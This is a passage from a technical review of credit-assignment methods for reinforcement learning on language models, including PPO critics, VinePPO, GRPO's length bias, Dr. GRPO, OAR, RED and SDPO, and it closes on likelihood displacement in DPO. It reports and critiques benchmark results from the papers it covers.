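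The other fix was to use separate values of λ for the critic and the actor. The critic learns at λ = 1, so the final reward reaches every prediction without being discounted. The actor keeps a lower λ to limit the noise in its updates. The table shows AIME accuracy with text limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| PPO with critic pretraining only | 29.4% |
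| PPO with critic pretraining and separate λ values | 41.9% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, GRPO reached 38.9% and the repaired PPO 48.8%.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing reward decay. Another test kept the critic's λ at 1 and varied the actor's. Accuracy was 41.3% with the actor's λ at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Pretraining alone also gave 29.4%. If that run also used λ = 1 for both models, the improvement to 41.9% came from less noise in the actor's updates, not from less decay in the critic's targets.

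Yuan and colleagues also argue that using a different λ for the actor adds no bias. This is true of the critic's prediction before a token, but at λ = 0.95 the estimate also uses the critic's predictions for the text after that token, and errors in those do add bias. The actor still depends on the critic after the repairs, so the critic has to be accurate.

### VAPO

The same group went further with VAPO, which Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, built by adding five more changes to PPO. One of them makes the actor's λ depend on the response's length l:

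λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

This formula gives 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.9975 for one of 8,000, so the final reward reaches back over a fixed share of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens. At any length, the reward's weight falls below 1% roughly a quarter of the way back from the end and is only about two billionths at the first token. The first three quarters of the response therefore still depend almost entirely on the critic.

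On the 2024 AIME, VAPO scored 60, compared with 5 for standard PPO and 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that has no critic. Three runs of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61. The researchers then removed each change in turn:

| Version of VAPO | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate λ values | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a looser limit on probability increases | 46 |
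| Without equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each prompt | 55 |

The three changes related to the critic and its λ values had the largest effects. The other four do not require a critic, and *VAPO* took three of them from DAPO and GRPO. The fourth was extra imitation of correct responses, and without it VAPO led DAPO by 4 points rather than 10. The 4-point lead is probably a fairer estimate of what the critic contributed.

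### Testing the critic with fresh continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, directly measured whether PPO's critic can tell good steps from bad ones, which a higher score at the end of training does not show. Their PPO runs used λ = 1, which had worked best in their tests, so reward decay could not explain any failures. They trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens.

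The researchers estimated the true value of a partial solution by having the current model continue it 256 times and taking the fraction of continuations that reached the right answer. They counted the critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this figure. For the larger model on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that were almost certain to fail and low values to ones almost certain to succeed.

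They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance.

A standard check had not revealed the problem. The critic's explained variance, the share of variation in values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because a critic can score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are hard, which doesn't help it choose among five steps in the same solution. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized common openings and could not generalize to the more varied text that followed.

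Their method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with fresh samples:

1. The model writes a response, and a program divides it into steps.
2. At the start of each step, the program feeds the prompt and the text so far back to the model, which writes nine separate continuations.
3. The average reward of these continuations is the estimated value at that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage. For the last step, the actual reward takes the place of the value after it.
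5. PPO updates the model on the original response and discards the continuations.

The estimates are right on average, even with one continuation per point. In one example, a problem gave f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asked for g(4). The model set x to 4 instead of solving f(x) = 4. That step got an advantage of −0.6, and the steps after it got zero.

An estimate from nine samples is still noisy, with a standard error of 0.17 if the true value is 0.5. In another example, two routine and correct steps in adding fractions got advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. A single underestimate of the value between them could produce this pattern, because it would lower the first step's advantage and raise the second's.

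VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both sets of problems, ahead of PPO, GRPO and three other methods. Its lead was larger on MATH, the harder set. The table shows the computing resources it used on MATH.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per training step, PPO | 80 s | 312 s |
| Average time per training step, VinePPO | 380 s | 583 s |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9-fold | 2.8-fold |
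| Reduction in total time | 3.0-fold | 1.51-fold |

For the smaller model, the average step times imply a saving of about 1.9-fold, so the threefold figure may be optimistic. Increasing the number of continuations on that model from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy and made training faster overall, even though each step took longer.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's gains to better value estimates, since the rest of the training was the same. But PPO and VinePPO also use the values differently. At λ = 1, PPO gives each token the final reward minus the value estimated before it, which includes the luck of everything written later. PPO's poor critic therefore made the updates noisier at this setting but did not bias them. VinePPO compares the values before and after a single step, which removes most of that luck.

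The number of extra tokens rises steeply with the length of the solution, because there are more starting points and each continuation is longer. With nine continuations per step, a 500-token solution in ten steps needs about 25,000 extra tokens, while a 10,000-token solution with steps of the same size needs about 9 million. Using longer steps is one way to reduce this number. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that estimating an advantage for every token was only marginally better than estimating one for each segment.

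### When feeding text back is not a full reset

VinePPO assumes that feeding the text back puts the model in the same state as before. This is correct in principle for an ordinary language model, because the state consists only of the tokens so far. In practice, a program that saves the response as text and tokenizes it again may split it differently, for example by turning a word the model wrote as two tokens into one. Rounding can also differ between software systems or batch sizes, which slightly changes the model's probabilities.

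Tools cause a more serious problem, because feeding a transcript back does not restore a file that the model has since overwritten or a web page that has changed. The continuations then start from a different situation, which can bias the value estimate no matter how many are sampled. The effect is probably small for mathematics problems without tools. For a software agent, a true reset would require copying its whole working environment at every starting point.

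### Newer critics

Larger critics do not seem to solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed when continuing partial solutions. They trained each size with ten random seeds. Errors were about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

The proposed explanation is that an ordinary critic must predict a value in a single pass through the network, and some values may take more sequential computation than one pass allows. Results in complexity theory show that such values exist if a widely held but unproven conjecture is true. They do not show that the values of partial solutions to mathematics problems are among them, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

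Shan and colleagues built a critic that writes out its reasoning before rating the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent average reward, because the same partial solution may be promising for a strong model but hopeless for a weak one. Even GPT-5 predicted values poorly without enough information about the actor. On six mathematics benchmarks, the reasoning critic led to better final performance than an ordinary critic or methods without a critic. Unlike an ordinary critic, it has to generate text for every segment it rates.

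Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, repeated the comparison with fresh continuations on longer responses, of up to 8,192 tokens. They checked how often PPO's critic correctly identified whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in a response. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin toss. In one response, the chance of success fell by 0.992 after an incorrect statement that an equation had only one solution, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

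Wang and colleagues changed the way the critic builds its predictions. If the reward is either 0 or 1, a value is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule describes how each new token changes it:

log-odds after the token = log-odds before it + log [ P(token | success) / P(token | failure) ]

The critic in TPPO outputs one number per token and adds them up to get the log-odds of success, instead of predicting each value separately. A token that is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones raises the log-odds. The critic still learns only from the final results.

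TPPO raised the overall mathematics score by 7.0 points over PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. But when the researchers held the actor fixed and compared critics trained with the same loss function, the new design increased the share of correct directions only from 50.7% to 52.7%, so it was still wrong almost half the time. For changes that stood out from the sampling noise, the share rose from 51.1% to 53.9%. These improvements are small to account for such large gains in score, which may also reflect steadier training or the different loss function.

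Others have changed the loss function alone. *Start Classifying* (2026) treats the critic's prediction as a classification problem instead of fitting a single number.

### OPPO: estimating value from the correct answer

*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule without a critic. It estimates how much each token should change the chance of success by having a model calculate the probability of every token in a finished response twice, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Tokens that become more probable when the answer is present count as evidence of success. This takes one extra pass over the response and no new samples.

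The starting value comes from the share of correct responses to the same prompt. If it is 0.4, the odds of success are 2 to 3. A token that is twice as likely in a successful response as in a failed one raises the odds to 4 to 3 and the value to 0.57, so its advantage is +0.17. The method gives the most credit where the result is still uncertain, so at a starting value of 0.99, the same token would add only 0.005.

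Bayes' rule compares a token's probability in successful responses with its probability in failed ones, but Li and colleagues approximate the second with the model's ordinary probability. The two are close when failure is almost certain. But when success and failure are equally likely, a token that is twice as likely in successful responses as in failed ones appears only 1.33 times as likely. The method is therefore inaccurate where it assigns the most credit. Li and colleagues also found that the errors accumulate as responses get longer.

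Some tokens also become more likely only because they resemble the answer, even in a wrong solution. To avoid rewarding them, OPPO gives every token in a response the sign of the whole response's advantage, before rescaling the results within the group. Without this rule, the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 49.5 to 43.0, below GRPO's 46.4, and the reward collapsed after about 150 training steps. The rule also limits what OPPO can correct. A good step in a failed solution may get a smaller penalty than under GRPO, but the method is not designed to reward it.

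With this safeguard, OPPO scored higher than GRPO on all seven mathematics, science and coding benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.2% for responses of up to 256 tokens and from 52.0% to 62.8% for those over 1,024. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to calculate the probabilities raised the AIME score further, to 51.3, but that version also benefits from the larger model's knowledge. Li and colleagues compared OPPO only with other methods that have no critic, so it is unclear whether OPPO would beat a method with a well-trained critic. OPPO also needs a known correct answer, which many writing and conversation tasks don't have.

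### Is a better critic worth the cost?

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that an ordinary critic for a 7-billion-parameter model, together with the data needed to train it, needs 112 gigabytes of GPU memory. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) instead uses several small critics, each trained on a different share of the prompts, and reports time and memory use close to GRPO's. Shan and colleagues found that critics don't improve with size, which supports using small ones. In *S3AC* (2026), the critic also helps choose training prompts before the model writes any responses.

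A critic can also fail in ways that the usual checks miss, as happened in the VinePPO study. Anyone who uses a critic at a low λ, where its errors bias the updates, should therefore test it against fresh continuations, at least on a sample of responses.

There is little reason to train a critic for short problems with answers that are easy to check, since GRPO can sample more responses and VinePPO can measure values directly. Both methods need a lot of compute when a single attempt takes tens of thousands of tokens or many calls to outside tools. A critic can learn from every attempt without repeating any of them, so an accurate critic would save the most compute on long tasks. But critics have been hardest to train on these tasks, and the best evidence that training one is worthwhile, VAPO's lead over DAPO, comes from one company's experiments on competition mathematics.

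## GRPO gives every token the same credit

GRPO avoids the difficulty of training a critic by giving every token in a response the same advantage. For response i in a group of G, this is Aᵢ, the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the response is Lᵢ tokens long, training maximizes

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

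Here ρᵢₜ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. As in PPO, the clip function limits this ratio to within ε of 1. (The original version of GRPO also penalizes drift from a reference model.) At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so the gradient of the objective with respect to each token's log-probability is Aᵢ/Lᵢ, apart from the constant factor 1/G.

The table adds invented lengths to the earlier example of eight responses, three right and five wrong, whose mean reward is 0.375.

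| Result | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 200 | +1.29 | +0.0065 |
| right | 400 | +1.29 | +0.0032 |
| right | 800 | +1.29 | +0.0016 |
| wrong | 100 | −0.77 | −0.0077 |
| wrong | 200 | −0.77 | −0.0039 |
| wrong | 400 | −0.77 | −0.0019 |
| wrong | 500 | −0.77 | −0.0015 |
| wrong | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.0008 |

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, but the amount depends heavily on the response's length. A token in the shortest wrong answer gets ten times the penalty of a token in the longest one.

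### Long wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias in GRPO that comes from dividing each response's loss by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Right answers get a larger reward per token when they are short, so training favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

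Dividing by the response length L does more than offset the larger number of tokens in a long response. It also keeps the baseline b from canceling out of the average update. The policy gradient multiplies the log-probability of the whole response by R − b, where R is the response's score, while GRPO multiplies it by (R − b)/L. A baseline cancels out only if it is the same for every possible response, and b/L varies with length.

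Dividing by response length favours longer responses after a mistake and shorter ones after a good step. Suppose the group's average reward is 0.375 and the model has just made a mistake that cuts its chance of success to 0.1. Before division, the average push from here is 0.1 − 0.375 = −0.275. That comes to −0.00275 per token if the response ends at 100 tokens, but only −0.000275 if it runs to 1,000. Training therefore favours the longer response, even if the extra text doesn't improve the answer. After a good step that raises the chance of success to 0.9, the average push is positive, so training favours stopping early. When the chance of success equals the group's average, the pushes cancel on average at every length, and training favours neither.

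To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH problems with GRPO and with a corrected version. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. The corrected version prevented this runaway growth and made wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, gave steadily longer responses as training went on. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its own work. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may partly explain it.

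Their own measurements suggest that the bias is not the main reason responses grew longer. On 500 MATH problems, right responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while wrong responses averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both kinds grew about eightfold, but the bias alone should have shortened the right ones. The comparison is imperfect because training turned many wrong answers into right ones, which changed the problems in each group.

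Other experiments support this explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a related training method and found that training on both right and wrong responses led to longer outputs than training on right responses alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) studied training on only right or only wrong responses and found the same performance trends with and without the correction, so the bias seems to affect length more than accuracy.

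Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including the one in Open-Reasoner-Zero, and found that all of them also divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

### Hard and easy prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different distortion, because it gives some prompts more weight than others. The standard deviation is small when nearly all responses to a prompt are right or nearly all are wrong, so the division enlarges the advantages on very easy and very hard prompts.

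| Right responses out of eight | Advantage without the division (right, wrong) | Advantage with it (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 |
| 7 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts with a 50% success rate. This is true only of the rarer outcome in each group. When one response succeeds and seven fail, the success gets an advantage of +2.65, but the average absolute value of the eight advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for an evenly split group. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, these averages would be 0.22 and 0.5, so the division narrows the gap without reversing it.

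The distortion amounts to a change of goal. Ignoring length, the average update in a large group for a prompt with success rate p is the gradient of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This equals the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of average accuracy. The difference is moderate with groups of eight, where one extra percentage point of success counts at most about 1.4 times as much on a very hard or very easy prompt as on one the model gets right half the time. The formula gives prompts the model has nearly mastered the same extra weight as very hard prompts, where some extra weight may be welcome.

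Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), that removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and the code divides the total by a constant, such as the maximum response length. In the group of eight above, every token in a right answer then gets +0.625 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.375, divided by the same constant whatever the response's length. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the others, uses the same advantages apart from a constant factor of 8/7.

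Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, so their comparison doesn't show how much the difficulty weighting mattered. With Dr. GRPO, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3% (13 of 30 problems) on the 2024 AIME in 27 hours on eight GPUs, but that score reflects their whole recipe. The guide recommends the correction when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

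### Tokens that influence the answer

Dr. GRPO still gives a decisive step and a filler word the same credit. Some researchers keep GRPO's advantage for the whole response but divide it unevenly among the tokens. To do this, they need evidence of which tokens matter.

One source of evidence is to remove a token and see whether the answer changes. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, call their method OAR. It works as follows:

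1. The model writes a response, and the program records the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the final answer.
2. For each token in the reasoning, the program replaces that token with a blank and computes the answer's probabilities again.
3. The token's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
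4. The program rescales the importances to run from 0 to 1. It then turns them into weights by shrinking those below a threshold, raising those above it, and adjusting the result so that the average weight is 1.
5. Each token gets the response's advantage multiplied by its weight.

Suppose five tokens have rescaled importances of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. With a threshold of 0.4 and the boost that Li and colleagues used, the tokens' weights are 0, 0.38, 0.77, 1.54 and 2.31. In a correct response with an advantage of +1.29, the last token's weighted advantage is +2.98 and the first token's is 0.

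Blanking out tokens one at a time takes an extra pass through the model for each one. A version that needs less compute adds a little random noise to the model's internal representation of the tokens and estimates every token's importance from a single backward pass.

The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks. One comparison method gives each token a random weight, and another gives more credit where the model was uncertain about the next token.

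| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| GRPO with random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| GRPO weighted by uncertainty | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR, single backward pass | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR, blanking out tokens | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

For the two 7-billion-parameter models, the averages mix accuracy on one attempt with the chance of at least one success in 32. On single attempts alone, blanking out tokens raised accuracy by 2.1 and 2.0 points. The control with random weights shows that uneven weights alone do not produce the gain, and that dividing credit at random lowers scores very little.

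Li and colleagues also tested whether OAR finds the tokens that matter. In correct solutions, they replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice and let the model finish. If the answer became wrong, they counted the token as pivotal. OAR ranked these tokens higher than the uncertainty method did.

That test leaves out wrong solutions, where a step can strongly influence the answer without being at fault. Suppose a solution sets up the right equation and then makes an arithmetic slip. Blanking out the equation would greatly change the final answer, so OAR may penalize the equation more than GRPO would. OAR's weights can't be negative, so it never rewards a good step in a failed solution. OAR can also give too little weight to an important fact that the solution states twice, because removing either copy leaves the answer unchanged.

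Attention weights, which describe how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one, offer another measure of influence. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these weights as links in a network and traces how much influence passes from the question to the answer through each token. Its method, FlowTracer, first works backwards from the answer to find how much of each token's influence reaches it. If a token has links of 0.5 to each of two later tokens, and these pass on 0.4 and 0.1 of their influence to the answer, the two routes carry 0.20 and 0.05. FlowTracer then sends 80% of the token's flow along the stronger route and 20% along the weaker one. This adjustment removes routes that never reach the answer, which would otherwise take credit away from early steps.

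Dong and colleagues tested the measure on GSM8K by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and regenerating the solution. Blocking the tokens with the highest flow changed the answer in 45.9% of cases and changed whether it was correct in 14.9%. The corresponding rates were 29.5% and 4.5% for random tokens, and 14.9% and 0.5% for the lowest-flow tokens. In training, FlowTracer gives more weight to the top 40% of tokens by flow and increases running time by 2.2% to 4.5%. Dong and colleagues report consistent gains on reasoning tasks.

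The method assumes that a token matters if information passes through it. But many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks, where the model seems to collect information from earlier tokens. If the model was almost certain to write a comma, the comma's gradient is close to zero and extra credit changes little, even if a lot of information passes through it. The method may help more with repeated variable names and mathematical operators. These also have high flow, and a different choice there could have changed the result.

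### Splitting a reward model's score

When the score comes from a reward model, the model itself can supply evidence about the tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model on every unfinished version of a response. Each token's reward is the change in score when it is added:

rₜ = R(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In one of their examples, the question is whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the reply begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 to the question alone and 0.6 after "Yes" is added. "Yes" then gets +0.5 credit, and the other words share +0.2.

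The rewards from any token to the end of the response add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. The reward model's score for the unfinished text therefore acts as a baseline. It doesn't depend on the next token, so at λ = 1 it adds no bias, however inaccurate it is. This explains why RED still beat ordinary PPO when Li and colleagues added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total the same. At a lower λ, RED depends on the reward model being able to score unfinished text accurately. Yuan and colleagues examined critics that began as copies of a reward model and found that they could not do this.

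The next table covers the researchers' question-answering task. Its last two columns show how GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers against the model's answers before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Reward score, PPO | Reward score, PPO with RED | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO | GPT-4 wins and losses, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1.46 | 3.48 | 33.5%, 31.5% | 59.5%, 20.5% |
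| Llama 3 8B | 3.97 | 5.63 | 38.0%, 25.5% | 44.5%, 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 | 4.50 | 28.5%, 22.0% | 33.5%, 28.5% |

RED's more precise credit raised the reward score for all three models, but in GPT-4's evaluations only the oldest model clearly improved. For the other two, losses rose about as much as wins. In an experiment on helpfulness and safety, adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, while the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

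Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method, attention-based credit, which divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights. On the question-answering task with LLaMA-7B, its reward score was −0.43, well below plain PPO's. They suggest that attention weights don't fully capture what determines the reward model's score.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, object to splitting such scores too finely. People judge qualities such as correctness and tone, which are properties of sentences. A single word has no clear share in them, so dividing the score by token can turn quirks of the reward model into training signals. Their method first rewrites each sentence in several ways and divides the reward among the sentences according to how the score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Chen and colleagues report steadier training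 and competitive results. However, since every share is positive, a good sentence in a response with a negative score still gets a negative reward.

### Re-scoring a response after seeing the answer

A model often rates its own steps differently when it is given more information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) builds on this with a method called SDPO, which uses one model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question and generates a response. The teacher's prompt also includes extra information, such as the correct answer, a verified solution or feedback from the environment. The teacher only computes the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's response. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

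*DemoPSD* (2026), which studies the same family of methods, writes the quantity to minimize as

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, y*, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where y* is the extra information. The gradient does not flow into the teacher, since the teacher could otherwise drift towards the student and ignore y*.

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the student gives "add" a probability of 60% and "multiply" 40%. With the correct solution y* in its prompt, the same model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38, and a training step makes "multiply" more likely and "add" less likely, whether the response succeeded or failed. A good step in a failed solution can therefore become more likely, which OAR does not allow. The formula contains no reward, so all the information about success has to come from y*.

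SDPO assumes that the tokens to which a model assigns higher probability when given the answer are the ones that would help it find the answer. This is often reasonable for the choice between adding and multiplying. It is riskier where the teacher, which is given the answer, would skip a step that the student needs, or would favour words only because they resemble the answer, a problem that OPPO also had to guard against. Hübotter and colleagues report that SDPO gains more with stronger models and leads to more concise reasoning. The shorter reasoning could be a benefit, or it could arise because the teacher doesn't need to work out the answer.

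### The case for one score

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that there is no need to model unfinished text, because people rate whole responses and no true reward exists for part of one. They reported that REINFORCE-style methods, with one score per response, matched or beat PPO at training models on human preferences.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) go further in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They allow that every token may have its own unobservable true reward, and prove that training does not require knowing these rewards. Suppose three tokens have hidden rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the rater reports only the total, 0.8. The second token should get credit for its own reward and the one after it, a total of 0.6, but REINFORCE gives it 0.8. The extra 0.2 belongs to the first token, and credit from earlier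 tokens cancels out on average. The same is true at every position, whatever the hidden rewards are.

By the theorem, a single score gives the right update on average. OAR and FlowTracer multiply that score by weights that depend on the chosen token and the text after it, and nothing guarantees that the average update then points in the right direction. Anyone who divides the score therefore needs to justify doing so. Splitting a score also adds no new information about what the rater wanted. In the OAR experiments, random weights had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that training tolerates a rough division of credit quite well.

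The experimental evidence is mixed. In the RED experiments on question answering with LLaMA-7B, PPO reached a reward score of 1.46 and RLOO reached −0.08. But GPT-4 slightly preferred RLOO's answers, which had 36.0% wins and 30.5% losses, compared with 33.5% and 31.5% for PPO. On summarization, PPO did better on both measures.

The theorem also requires the score to equal the sum of the token rewards, discounted in the same way if there is a discount. If a rater overlooks a false claim in the middle of a response, the update is an unbiased estimate, but for the wrong goal. The same is true if the reasoning matters too but the checker looks only at the final answer, so some researchers score the reasoning steps.

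The responses must also come from the current policy. PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch and clip the probability ratios, so the result is only approximately unbiased. He et al. list GRPO among the methods the theorem covers, but the formula in their proof doesn't divide by response length. Dividing by length stops the baseline from canceling, as the rambling example showed. The theorem therefore fits Dr. GRPO much better than GRPO as first published.

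Even when every condition holds, it may take a very large number of samples to get a correct average. Suppose responses succeed half the time, and a good token at some point raises the chance to 52%. With a baseline of 0.5, the token's average push is the correct +0.02, but it takes about 2,500 responses with that token at that point for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the token raises the chance to 70%, about 21 responses are enough.

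How well one score works therefore depends on how many choices determine the result. GRPO can find the important choices with a moderate number of samples if there are only a few, as the tests of OAR and FlowTracer suggest is true for school mathematics, but when success depends on hundreds of small choices, most of the updates to each one are noise. The model uses shared parameters for similar contexts, so it can combine evidence across prompts without seeing the same text thousands of times, but nobody can predict how much this helps.

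He and colleagues don't dispute the point about noise, despite their title. They note that GRPO uses one baseline for all positions in a response, although good and bad partial solutions have very different chances of success. They think PPO with a well-trained critic may do better, and they propose TRePO, which estimates the value at selected points by generating new continuations, much as VinePPO does. Their theorem shows that a separate *reward* for each token is unnecessary, but a separate *advantage* for each token, which can be computed from the same single score, may still be useful.

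### Comparing the reported gains

Most gains from dividing credit more finely are a few points, so it matters how reliable and comparable they are. Zhang's survey covers 56 credit assignment methods and 13 related papers, published between January 2024 and July 2026. For 42 of the 56 methods, Zhang checked what the papers report about their comparison methods, computing budgets, statistical uncertainty and overhead. Zhang does not rank the methods, because their experiments differ too much.

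Part of the difficulty is that the methods measure different things. Zhang points out that credit for a token is a comparison with some alternative, and that different alternatives define different quantities. OAR compares a token with a blank during training and with the model's second choice when testing its importance scores. RED compares the text with and without the token, and SDPO compares the model's token probabilities before and after it is given the answer. A token can rank high on one measure and low on another even when both are calculated correctly. Zhang treats critics and similar scores as predictions until someone has checked them by changing the action from a restored starting point, as the second-choice test does for OAR in correct solutions.

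Differences in set-up can also affect scores more than the methods under study do. Li and colleagues used OAR to raise the 2024 AIME score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 31.2 to 33.5. Starting from the same model, Liu and colleagues reached 43.3 with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't distinguish between tokens. This doesn't show that Dr. GRPO is better, because the two groups used different training problems, and Li and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens while Liu and colleagues allowed 3,000. The wording around the question also affects scores. Before any reinforcement learning, the same model averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when prompted with only the question, 26.5% with one standard template and 0.0% with another.

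A two-point difference between papers therefore means nothing. A gain of that size within one paper is better evidence if the two runs differ only in how they divide the credit. The comparison between OAR and random weights nearly meets this condition. It would be stronger with several training runs per method. Starting from Dr. GRPO would also help, because a new token weighting could not then gain merely by offsetting GRPO's length bias.

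## When penalising wrong responses makes right ones less likely

OAR, FlowTracer and RED change the size of each token's reward or penalty, but they do not control how penalising one piece of text affects other text that the model writes with the same parameters. Training can therefore make good responses less likely even when it penalises only bad ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement and studied it in a simpler kind of training that compares pairs of responses.

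### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In each pair, a person or another model has preferred one response, y⁺, and rejected the other, y⁻. DPO needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. It minimizes the loss

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π₀ is the model before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose their log-probabilities start at −10 and −12 and end at −15 and −25. The gap has grown from 2 to 10, so the loss has fallen, but the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before.

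Several groups had already noticed that the probabilities of both the preferred and the dispreferred response tend to fall in DPO. They blamed limited model capacity, long responses, the mixture of many training examples, or the supervised training that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues ruled out most of these explanations by training on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the lowest probability that the preferred word reached during training, averaged over ten prompts.

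| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

In the last row, displacement was harmless because the probability went to words with the same meaning. In the other three rows, some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. This happened when the preferred and rejected words were similar. Results were similar for models trained without the supervised stage.

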